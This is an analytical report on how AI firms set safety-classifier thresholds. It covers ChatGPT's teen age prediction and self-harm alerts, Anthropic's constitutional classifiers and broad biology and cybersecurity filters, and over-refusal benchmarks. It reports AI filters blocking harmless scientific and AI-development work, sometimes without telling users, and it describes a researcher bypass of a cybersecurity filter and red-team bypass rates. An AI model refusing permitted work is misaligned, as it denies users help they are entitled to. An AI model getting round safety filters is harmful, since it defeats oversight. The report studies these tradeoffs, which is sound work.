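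The system uses signals such as the account's age, the times of day when someone uses it, and the age they have given. Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, "If there is doubt, we'll play it safe". OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) states that the company treats someone as under 18 if it is not confident about their age or has incomplete information.

This rule implies a low threshold, as a rough calculation shows. About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Suppose there are also 800 million adults. If OpenAI knew nothing about a user, the chance that the user was a minor would be one in nine, or 11%. Treating that user as a minor makes sense only if leaving a minor in the adult version is at least eight times as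 bad as restricting an adult.

### How accurate is the age classifier?

OpenAI has not published an error rate, but The Decoder reports that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million teenagers a week. Its recall for minors at those times was therefore about 88%.

No comparable figure exists for adults treated as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes frustrated adults in teen mode but doesn't count them. The number could be very large. A good classifier might produce scores for minors and adults that form two bell curves three standard deviations apart. If it catches 88% of minors, it wrongly restricts 3.4% of adults, or 27 million of the 800 million adults. Lowering the threshold to catch 95% of minors would protect another 7 million minors but restrict another 43 million adults.

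A test in late 2026 suggests that OpenAI gives users more benefit of the doubt than its rule implies. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes the test, which was run by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Its testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in at least one reply, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

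A week-old account whose owner claims to be 13 is surely a doubtful case. However, the testers were adults posing as teenagers, and may have used the accounts at times or in ways typical of adults. The experiment also doesn't show how ChatGPT treats accounts with months of history. Common Sense Media had a reason to look for failures, because it wants OpenAI to close ChatGPT to minors until its protections work. But OpenAI could answer the finding by publishing its own error rates.

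Three weeks later OpenAI said it had strengthened the system, which now keeps checking new signals and can move an account at any time. More signals should make the classifier more accurate, but repeated checks also give an adult more chances to be wrongly flagged. If each monthly check independently flagged 1% of adults, about 11% would be flagged at least once in a year. The real figure would be lower, because an adult who passes one check will usually pass the next.

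### How adults can correct the mistake

A misclassified adult keeps the account but loses access to some content, such as graphic violence and romantic role play. To regain access, the adult can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once the adult's age is verified, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

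In January, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a fast and simple way to verify their age. But according to its current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, only adults whom an updated prediction moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, while others have to check whether the option is available for their account. A fault in the mobile app currently shows the option to some people who can't use it.

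For most adults this is a smaller burden than a police visit or a lost account, but Altman acknowledged that asking for identification is a "privacy compromise". Some adults will put up with the teen version rather than scan their face, so the number who verify would be only a minimum for the number wrongly restricted. Successful appeals likewise give only a minimum for wrongful removals.

### Conversations about self-harm

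For self-harm, much of the change has been in what ChatGPT does after it recognizes a risk. In 2025 OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to help users hurt themselves and to direct them to real-world support, but admitted that these safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In April 2026 it said it had improved ChatGPT's recognition of subtle warning signs across long conversations. Such an improvement would mean a better classifier, but the announcement included no error rates.

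Since September 2025, a flag can also lead to a parental alert. A parent with a linked account may receive a message if the system and human reviewers find signs that the teenager is in acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced additional alerts about eating disorders. The privacy-software company Proton, citing Engadget, reports that an employee reviews every flagged conversation before an alert goes out, with the goal of notifying the parent within an hour of the teenager's prompt.

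OpenAI has thus set itself a deadline, and the classifier's threshold determines how many conversations its staff must review in time. Suppose 10 million teenagers have linked accounts and the classifier flags one in 1,000 of them each week. Staff would have to review about 60 conversations an hour. At ten minutes each, that takes ten people on duty at all times. If OpenAI lowered the threshold enough to flag ten times as many, it would need 100 people on duty. A company that doesn't hire that many reviewers can still meet its deadline by keeping the threshold high.

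Common Sense Media's results are consistent with a high threshold. On new accounts, testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. The group received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, which may explain some of the misses, but Fowler writes that others occurred well after those first hours.

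ChatGPT named crisis hotlines less often after OpenAI launched the teen version, which was promised to offer stronger protection. In answers to prompts that clinical reviewers said called for a crisis resource, the share naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional also fell, from 68% to 58%, though ChatGPT encouraged teenagers more often to talk to a trusted adult. The tests can't show whether OpenAI raised a threshold for mentioning hotlines or trained the model to answer differently.

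In October 2024, as a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, said it had added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention line when they type certain phrases. A year later it announced another new rule, which would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations. The company would no longer have to decide which of a teenager's conversations were dangerous, but enforcing the ban would depend entirely on working out which users were teenagers.

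Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* discusses OpenAI's 2025 changes in the context of lawsuits over self-harm and sexualized conversations involving several companies. By October 2026, OpenAI faced at least a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide. A newer suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman a plan to murder her husband. These plaintiffs object to what the chatbot said, which gives OpenAI a reason to make it refuse more, whereas the Tumbler Ridge suits give the company a reason to report more.

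State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to another Tech Policy Press article, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states sued too late to influence the teen version, which OpenAI launched in August. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI could reduce its exposure to that charge by lowering its thresholds or by promising parents less.

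## How do AI laboratories set thresholds for dangerous requests?

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic tried out a weapons filter that flagged about one request in 2,000. Six months later it released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, with a filter that blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic chose both settings itself. New laws on advanced AI punish procedural failures, such as not reporting a serious incident, but none makes a single dangerous answer an offence.

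### Three ways to choose

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests, and 100 of them could help somebody build a weapon. Its classifier is better than the one in the million-item example because its bell curves are four standard deviations apart instead of two. The table compares three rules for setting the threshold, which is measured in standard deviations above the average harmless request.

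| Rule | Threshold | Misses, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize expected cost, if a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm | 2.0 | 2 | 2.3 million |
| Refuse at most 0.1% of harmless requests | 3.1 | 18 | 100,000 |
| Let no known harmful example through (100 examples) | about 1.5 | fewer than 1 | about 7 million |
| Let no known harmful example through (10,000 examples) | about 0.15 | almost none | about 44 million |

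Minimizing expected cost is the best rule for a firm that knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but nobody knows how much harm an average dangerous answer does. If a miss were 10 million times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would block 7.7% of harmless requests instead of 2.3%. If a miss were 100,000 times as bad, the best threshold would block 0.5%.

A refusal budget avoids this problem, because it is Neyman and Pearson's cap on one error rate. It is also easy to check without labelling requests. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the share of requests that a filter flags is almost the same as its false-alarm rate. But the budget still implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In this example, a limit of 0.1% is right only if a miss is about 13,000 times as bad. The threshold also stays the same if the company releases a more dangerous model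 without changing the budget.

If a laboratory sets its threshold to block every known harmful example, the threshold depends entirely on the harmful example with the lowest score. Collecting more examples can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged, so a laboratory that studies attacks more thoroughly can end up blocking more harmless requests.

### The "pessimistic" threshold in practice

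Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tested this last rule in *Beyond Red-Teaming* on three classifiers they had trained to recognize toxic text. They set the "pessimistic" threshold at the lowest score among 100 harmful test items and compared it with a balanced threshold, which maximizes recall minus the false-alarm rate. The error counts below follow from the precision and recall they report for 100 harmful and 100 harmless items.

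| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Misses | False alarms | Pessimistic threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 14 | 6 | 0.13 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 15 | 25 | 0.15 | 0 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0 | 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 3 |

For BERT, a small and fairly old language model, the pessimistic threshold catches 14 more harmful items than the balanced threshold and raises 53 more false alarms. That is about four extra false alarms for each additional catch, on a test set where half the items are harmful. If only one item in 1,000 were harmful, there would be about 3,800 for each additional catch. For Llama, the best classifier of the three, the pessimistic threshold adds no false alarms, because the balanced threshold already catches every harmful item in the test.

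Catching all 100 test items is only a weak guarantee that a threshold will catch future harmful items. Even if those items resemble the sample, the next one has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below all of them, and requests written to evade a filter will not resemble the sample. Kezins and colleagues had about 10,000 other harmful items from the same collection, and for all three classifiers some of these scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below every threshold in the table. A threshold low enough to catch them would probably flag most harmless text as well, and a single mislabelled example could push the threshold that low.

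They also looked for a mathematical guarantee that would cover more than the items they had tested. They drew boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of known harmful items, then calculated the lowest score that any point in each box could receive. For every classifier, this score was below even the pessimistic threshold. A looser method, which fitted bell-shaped distributions to the same representations, estimated that 55% of harmful content would score above BERT's balanced threshold and 100% above its pessimistic one. The second estimate can't be literally true, because BERT scored some harmful items below the pessimistic threshold.

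### Limiting the danger in what gets through

Messoudi and Mansar instead capped the share of harmful items among those a system lets through. They tested six caps, from 5% to 50%, on 47 combinations of model and test set. When they chose the most permissive threshold that met the cap on a labelled sample, the harmful share exceeded the cap in 52% of the cases they could measure, because this method leaves no margin for sampling error. When they treated the raw scores as probabilities, the share exceeded the cap in 42% of cases, but by much more on average.

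Learn Then Test, the stricter procedure, rarely exceeded the budget but often found no acceptable threshold. With a budget of 5%, it found one in only 10 of the 47 combinations.

Staying within a budget can also mean rejecting many harmless requests. On one moderation test set with a 15% budget, the strict procedure cut the harmful share of the prompts a specialist guard model accepted from 38% to 12%, but it also cut the share of harmless prompts accepted from 93% to 61%. On another test set, the same procedure raised the share of harmless prompts a different model accepted from 69% to 97%, because the threshold based on that model's raw scores had been needlessly low.

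For requests about weapons, the main obstacle is the amount of data needed. Certifying that at most a fraction α of allowed requests are harmful, with an error probability δ, takes a sample of at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) allowed requests, even if none of them is harmful. With δ at 10%, a limit of 5% takes 45 requests, and a limit of one in a million takes about 2.3 million. Laboratories therefore pay people to attack their filters, which produces dangerous examples faster than waiting for them to appear in ordinary traffic. These attacks show how hard a filter is to get past, but they don't show how many real dangerous requests it misses.

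### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's weapons filters use a refusal budget. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes the first version. The filter's developers wrote a "constitution" of rules about what it should allow and block, then used a language model to generate training examples from those rules. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

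Anthropic reported at the time that the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get past the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. They also increased computing use by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That increase would mean 380,000 more refusals per 100 million harmless requests.

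Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The researchers typically set thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then hired people to attack the resulting systems.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Refusals on live traffic | Serious bypasses per million attack queries |
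|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage filter | 28 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop probably came from better tuning and training rather than the new design, since the earlier design refused only 0.073% of requests when Cunningham and colleagues tuned it to their budget. The clearest gain is in computation, which is now about 1% of that needed to run the model.

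The evidence that the final system is harder to bypass is weaker than the table suggests. Attackers found one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. If the final system were no harder to bypass than the earlier one, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious bypass in that many attempts.

The refusal rate for some users can also be much higher than the average. Cunningham and colleagues found that one component of the final system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. Suppose 1% of all requests concern biology or chemistry, and all the false alarms are among them. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean the filter refuses 5% of harmless scientific requests.

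### A cheap screen and a stronger check

A social network can send doubtful posts to a human reviewer, but a chatbot has to answer within seconds. AI companies therefore send doubtful requests to a stronger classifier. In Anthropic's final system, a probe that uses very little compute scores the model's internal activity for signs of danger. When the score is high enough, a separate language model checks the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

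During a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of requests to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At the same threshold, the probe alone would have refused 110 times as many requests as the whole system.

The stronger classifier checks only the requests that the screen flags, so the screen needs high recall. If the screen catches 98% of dangerous requests and the stronger classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%. In their first two-stage filter, Cunningham and colleagues set the screen's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks and gave the stronger classifier a refusal budget of 0.1%. In effect, they used a softer version of the pessimistic rule for the screen, because a false alarm there only uses computing time, and a budget for the stronger classifier, because a false alarm there denies the user an answer.

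OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the first stage, a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology. Such a screen sends students' biology homework to the second stage, which takes some computing power, but the screen itself doesn't refuse any requests.

### Blocking almost all biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's biology filter behaved much like a topic screen with no second stage. The company said in its launch announcement that it would send most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tell users. Similar filters covered cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities.

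Anthropic reported that these filters together triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Its earlier filter flagged 0.05% of requests, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because one counts sessions and the other counts requests. If each session contained 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of requests, or about five times the earlier rate.

Anthropic gave two reasons for such a low threshold in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026): misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", and Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities not available anywhere else. The second reason matters because the harm from missing a dangerous request is only what the answer adds to the harm the user could have done without it.

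The other reason was speed, since waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Releasing Fable 5 with the broad filter let Anthropic start selling it sooner. Programmers were better off with that version than with no Fable 5, but biologists got much less out of the early release.

A false alarm also does less harm when the request goes to a weaker model than when it is refused, which justifies a lower threshold. In the example with 100 million requests, making a false alarm one-tenth as harmful has the same effect as making a miss ten times as harmful, so the best filter would block 7.7% of harmless requests instead of 2.3%. But the weaker model's answer is not always a good substitute. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the filters and that some users' sessions stopped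 in the middle of a task.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new filter is right about what to let through, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no recall figure. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more misses.

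### How one bypass took a model offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A platform that runs out of time to review posts may likewise treat all the unread ones alike.

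Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is unusually direct evidence that a penalty for a miss led a laboratory to accept more false alarms.

The miss may have done no harm. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. If so, the company lost 19 days of sales over an answer its users could have got elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass.

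Even before the order, Anthropic had set the cybersecurity filter to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. One advantage is that a small bypass may reach only the harmless requests inside the margin, so a company that expects attacks has a reason to block more than the break-even rule implies for ordinary users.

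### What counts as a false alarm?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Fable 5.1, defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, a vaccine researcher's legitimate virology question that goes to a weaker model is not a false positive, because Anthropic intends to block virology. The definition this report uses for other classifiers would count the same question as a false alarm.

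The choice of definition affects Anthropic's claims of progress. *Made with Fable 5.1* promises that the cybersecurity filter will intervene about 60% less on average per session of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the drop comes from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. The filter previously blocked those requests by design, so allowing them reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate. The same announcement describes the 85% improvement in biology as a drop in flags on harmless elementary and medical questions, whereas the August post applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks.

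The system card gives some evidence about how thresholds vary with danger. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its stronger hacking abilities, and its filters are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. This is consistent with the break-even rule, under which filters should trigger more easily when a miss would do more harm. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but that result concerns the model's own trained behaviour, so it is little evidence of how often Fable 5.1's separate filters block harmless requests.

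Customers can only report false alarms they notice. Fable 5 initially limited its help with developing advanced AI models without telling users. After complaints, Anthropic made those limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hidden limits produce fewer complaints, so the company sees less of the harm that a low threshold does to users.

### Access for vetted professionals

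If Anthropic knows who is asking, it can block fewer harmless requests without loosening its filters for everyone. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters. The public gets Fable 5.1, while vetted life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for professional research. Anthropic plans similar access for security specialists. It enrolled the first life scientists in partnership with the US government, and so far only a set of American organizations has access.

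Vetting users should lower the base rate of dangerous requests, which raises the best threshold. Suppose one request in 100 million from vetted users is dangerous, rather than the one in a million from the public. With the classifier from the earlier example and the same penalties for errors, the share of harmless requests that the filter should block falls from 2.3% to about 0.08%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a virologist's harmless questions look much more like dangerous ones than most people's do. On the other hand, a false alarm does more harm when it interrupts drug development.

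Professional credentials alone are a poor guide to intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company's wording doesn't make clear whether the scientists meant to build a weapon. Still, the people most able to misuse advanced biology are often trained biologists, so a vetting programme has to check more than an applicant's degree and employer.

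Vetting is also a classifier with two kinds of error. A programme that admits only established American organizations keeps out most impostors, but it also excludes legitimate applicants such as a researcher in Kenya or a security specialist who works alone. They remain subject to the public threshold even if their work is harmless.

### What the law penalizes

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. These laws mainly regulate how a company manages risk.

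| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
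| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk (fines possible since August 2026) | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Anthropic's system card lists the Californian law and the EU's code of practice among the rules that the company's compliance framework is meant to satisfy. Under such rules, a dangerous answer matters mostly as evidence that a company's safeguards were inadequate, or as an incident that it failed to report. A company that promises a filter in its Californian framework but doesn't run it could be in breach even if nobody asks a dangerous question.

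Filters sometimes fail to run, and then their thresholds make no difference. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers were inactive for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Rules about process suit this kind of failure better than a fine for each dangerous answer, because a regulator can check whether a filter was on without knowing what anyone did with the answers.

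These fines probably explain only part of the weight Anthropic gives to misses. Suppose one more miss raises the chance of a fine by 1 in 100,000, and a false alarm costs the company 10 cents. A Californian fine of $1 million then makes a miss 100 times as costly as a false alarm. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would make a miss 60,000 times as costly. Both ratios are far below the million used in the earlier example, but the EU ratio is above the 13,000 that a 0.1% refusal budget implied there. On these assumptions, the EU fine alone could justify refusing 0.1% of harmless requests.

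Anthropic has other reasons to avoid missing a dangerous request, including the risk of an attack, lawsuits after one, and another order like the one in June. The three laws leave the size of the safety margin to the company and impose no fines for blocking harmless research.

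## What do over-refusal benchmarks reveal about thresholds?

Over-refusal benchmarks show that AI models differ widely in how readily they refuse harmless requests. Combined with tests on harmful requests, these benchmarks can also help show whether a model refuses more because it has a lower threshold or because it is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They can't show why a developer chose a particular threshold.

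### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Models refuse few ordinary requests, so researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these, written by hand, with 25 of each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Prompts of other types involve violence in a video game, ask what a particular crime is, or ask for a fictional character's password.

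They then changed a few words in these prompts to produce 200 harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a person. A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the harmless prompts but fails on the harmful ones. A model that reacts only to alarming words treats both versions the same way.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of harmless prompts and produced 80,000 of them for *OR-Bench*. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests, then rewrote each one into five versions that were meant to be harmless but likely to provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each version was harmless. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts and a hard set of about 1,000 harmless prompts that several leading models had refused.

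### A lower threshold or a better classifier?

If one model refuses fewer harmless prompts than another and at least as many harmful ones, it is better at telling the two kinds apart. If it refuses fewer of both, it may just have a higher threshold for refusing.

In the million-item example with a cost ratio of 100, the best threshold catches about 8,400 harmful items and raises 158,000 false alarms. A better classifier, which separates harmful and harmless items by three standard deviations instead of two, catches about 9,300 harmful items and raises about 67,000 false alarms. The firm could also reduce false alarms to 67,000 by raising the old classifier's threshold, but it would then catch only 6,900 harmful items.

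The same bell curves can turn a model's two refusal rates into an estimate of its separation, the distance between the centres of the two curves. Let z(p) be the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve to the point that has a share p of the curve below it. Then

separation = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused).

The table applies this formula to the full refusals that Röttger and colleagues counted. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

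| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 97.5% | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 3.5 |

Llama 2's system prompt worked almost exactly like a lower refusal threshold. With it, the model refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, but distinguished between them about as well as before. GPT-4 was a better classifier than Llama 2 without the system prompt, since it refused the same share of harmful prompts and less than half as many harmless ones.

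The safety prompt lowered Mistral's refusal threshold and apparently also improved its separation of harmful from safe prompts. The instructions may have led the model to use information it had not been using, or the improvement may be an artifact of bell curves that fit its results badly. The test included only 200 harmful prompts, so small differences in separation are weak evidence of a real change.

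Meta removed the Llama 2 system prompt after criticism that included an early version of this study. Public complaints about false alarms can therefore raise a threshold, at least when the change is as easy as deleting some instructions.

### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models twice, by how many harmful prompts they refused and by how many prompts from the hard set they refused. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One would expect this if the models were about equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and differed mainly in their thresholds.

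Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 show the tradeoff. The March 2023 version refused 57% of the hard set and the January 2024 version only 13%, but the later version also refused fewer harmful prompts (62%). GPT-4 refused about as few harmless prompts as the later GPT-3.5 and many more harmful ones, so it was a better classifier.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no relationship between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful answers. Across 21 models that anyone can download, the correlation was −0.03.

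| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

DeepSeek and Llama differ as two models with different thresholds would, since each makes few errors of one kind and more of the other. Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both, so they differ in quality. Differences in threshold lower the correlation and differences in quality raise it, so the two effects can cancel out. With only 21 models, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

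The two studies also define a miss differently. If a model responds to a racist question by correcting its premise, Al Hasan and Biswas count the answer as safe, whereas Cui and colleagues count it as a failure to refuse. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), which scores models on whether they refuse harmful requests, also found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

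Al Hasan and Biswas show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe. They also conclude that over-refusal and harmful compliance are effectively independent, but that is too strong as a claim about any single model. If a developer lowers a model's threshold without improving the model, it will still refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones.

### Recent models

XSTest has become too easy for the leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models on several public benchmarks in August 2026. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, and HarmBench is a set of harmful ones. The last column shows the separation formula applied to results from the OR-Bench hard set and HarmBench.

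| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench hard set (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% | 2.2 |
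| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% | 2.4 |

Haiku 4.5 refused nearly five times as many prompts from the hard set as Gemini 3 Flash, but it also refused more of the harmful prompts. The two models separate the harmful prompts from the hard set about equally well, so most of the difference in refusals seems to come from their thresholds. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures are probably too low, because they leave out requests that OpenAI's systems blocked before the model answered.

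The figures for Opus 5 include blocks by Anthropic's input filter. The filter accounted for 74% of the refusals on the hard set, and the model itself wrote the rest.

An average over many topics can also hide a very low threshold for one of them. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology prompts 92% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 42% of the time. Each figure comes from only 12 prompts, asked five times each, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Refusal rates also depended on how the prompts were framed. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all prompts, benign and otherwise, in their original framing and 87% in another.

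### Comparing filters at the same refusal budget

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (November 2026) shows that comparing two filters can be misleading when their refusal rates differ. The study put Jev, a model that returns a probability of harm, in front of a small chatbot and tested the combination on 720 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest.

With a single threshold of 0.5, the system refused 10.8% of harmless prompts and answered 2.4% of harmful ones. In a two-stage version, the chatbot drafted an answer to any prompt that scored between 0.3 and 0.9, and Jev then checked the draft. This version refused fewer harmless prompts (4.0%) but answered more harmful ones (5.6%).

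When the researchers raised the simple filter's single threshold to 0.765, it refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same share as the two-stage filter, and answered fewer harmful ones (4.6%). The two-stage filter was therefore worse at its original settings, although its second stage seems to reduce over-refusal. The researchers then tuned both filters to the same refusal budgets.

| Refusal budget | Harmful prompts answered, single threshold | Harmful prompts answered, two-stage filter |
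|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

The two-stage filter answered about five fewer harmful prompts out of 720 at the smaller budget and two fewer at the larger one. Even that difference may be luck, because the researchers chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same prompts. When they instead chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the other 40%, the advantage disappeared, and both filters answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts.

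Both filters also exceeded the researchers' 10% cap on refusals in that test, refusing 14 of the 100 new harmless prompts. If the true rate were 10%, chance would produce at least 14 refusals about one time in eight. To measure a refusal rate of about 10% to within one percentage point, a firm would need around 3,500 harmless prompts.

Changing the threshold cannot fix some errors. Jev scored a question about choking an opponent in judo at 0.88 and one about sniping a local politician at 0.47. A single threshold low enough to block the second question would also block the first.

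Li and Zhan (2026) give an example of a better classifier in *Safe Responses Matter*. Their filter, built for models that accept both pictures and text, uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be harmful. On one model, the filter missed 5.5% of harmful cases and raised false alarms on 7.5% of safe ones. A rival filter that they retrained on the same data missed 9.5% and raised false alarms on 11.2%. A third filter refused everything, so it missed no harmful cases but raised false alarms on all the safe ones.

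Li and Zhan added matching pictures to XSTest's prompts, and the better filter still refused 58% of the harmless ones on one model and 63% on another. A classifier can separate harmful from harmless prompts well in one test and poorly in another where the harmless prompts look more dangerous.

### The default threshold of 0.5

Many developers use a threshold of 0.5 out of habit. Tasawong and colleagues tried other values on SEA-SafeguardBench, their test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages and English. They measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall. For two purpose-built safety models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. For Gemma-3 27B, a general model they used as a filter, F1 hardly changed with the threshold.

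These results suggest that the two safety models' scores run too low for 0.5 to be a sensible cut-off. They don't suggest that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, because F1 doesn't measure how bad each kind of error is, and in much of the benchmark about half the examples are harmful, unlike in real traffic.

A firm that moves its threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 may therefore just be correcting a bad default. If the change came just after a new law took effect, an outsider could easily mistake it for a response to the law.

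### How reliable are the scores?

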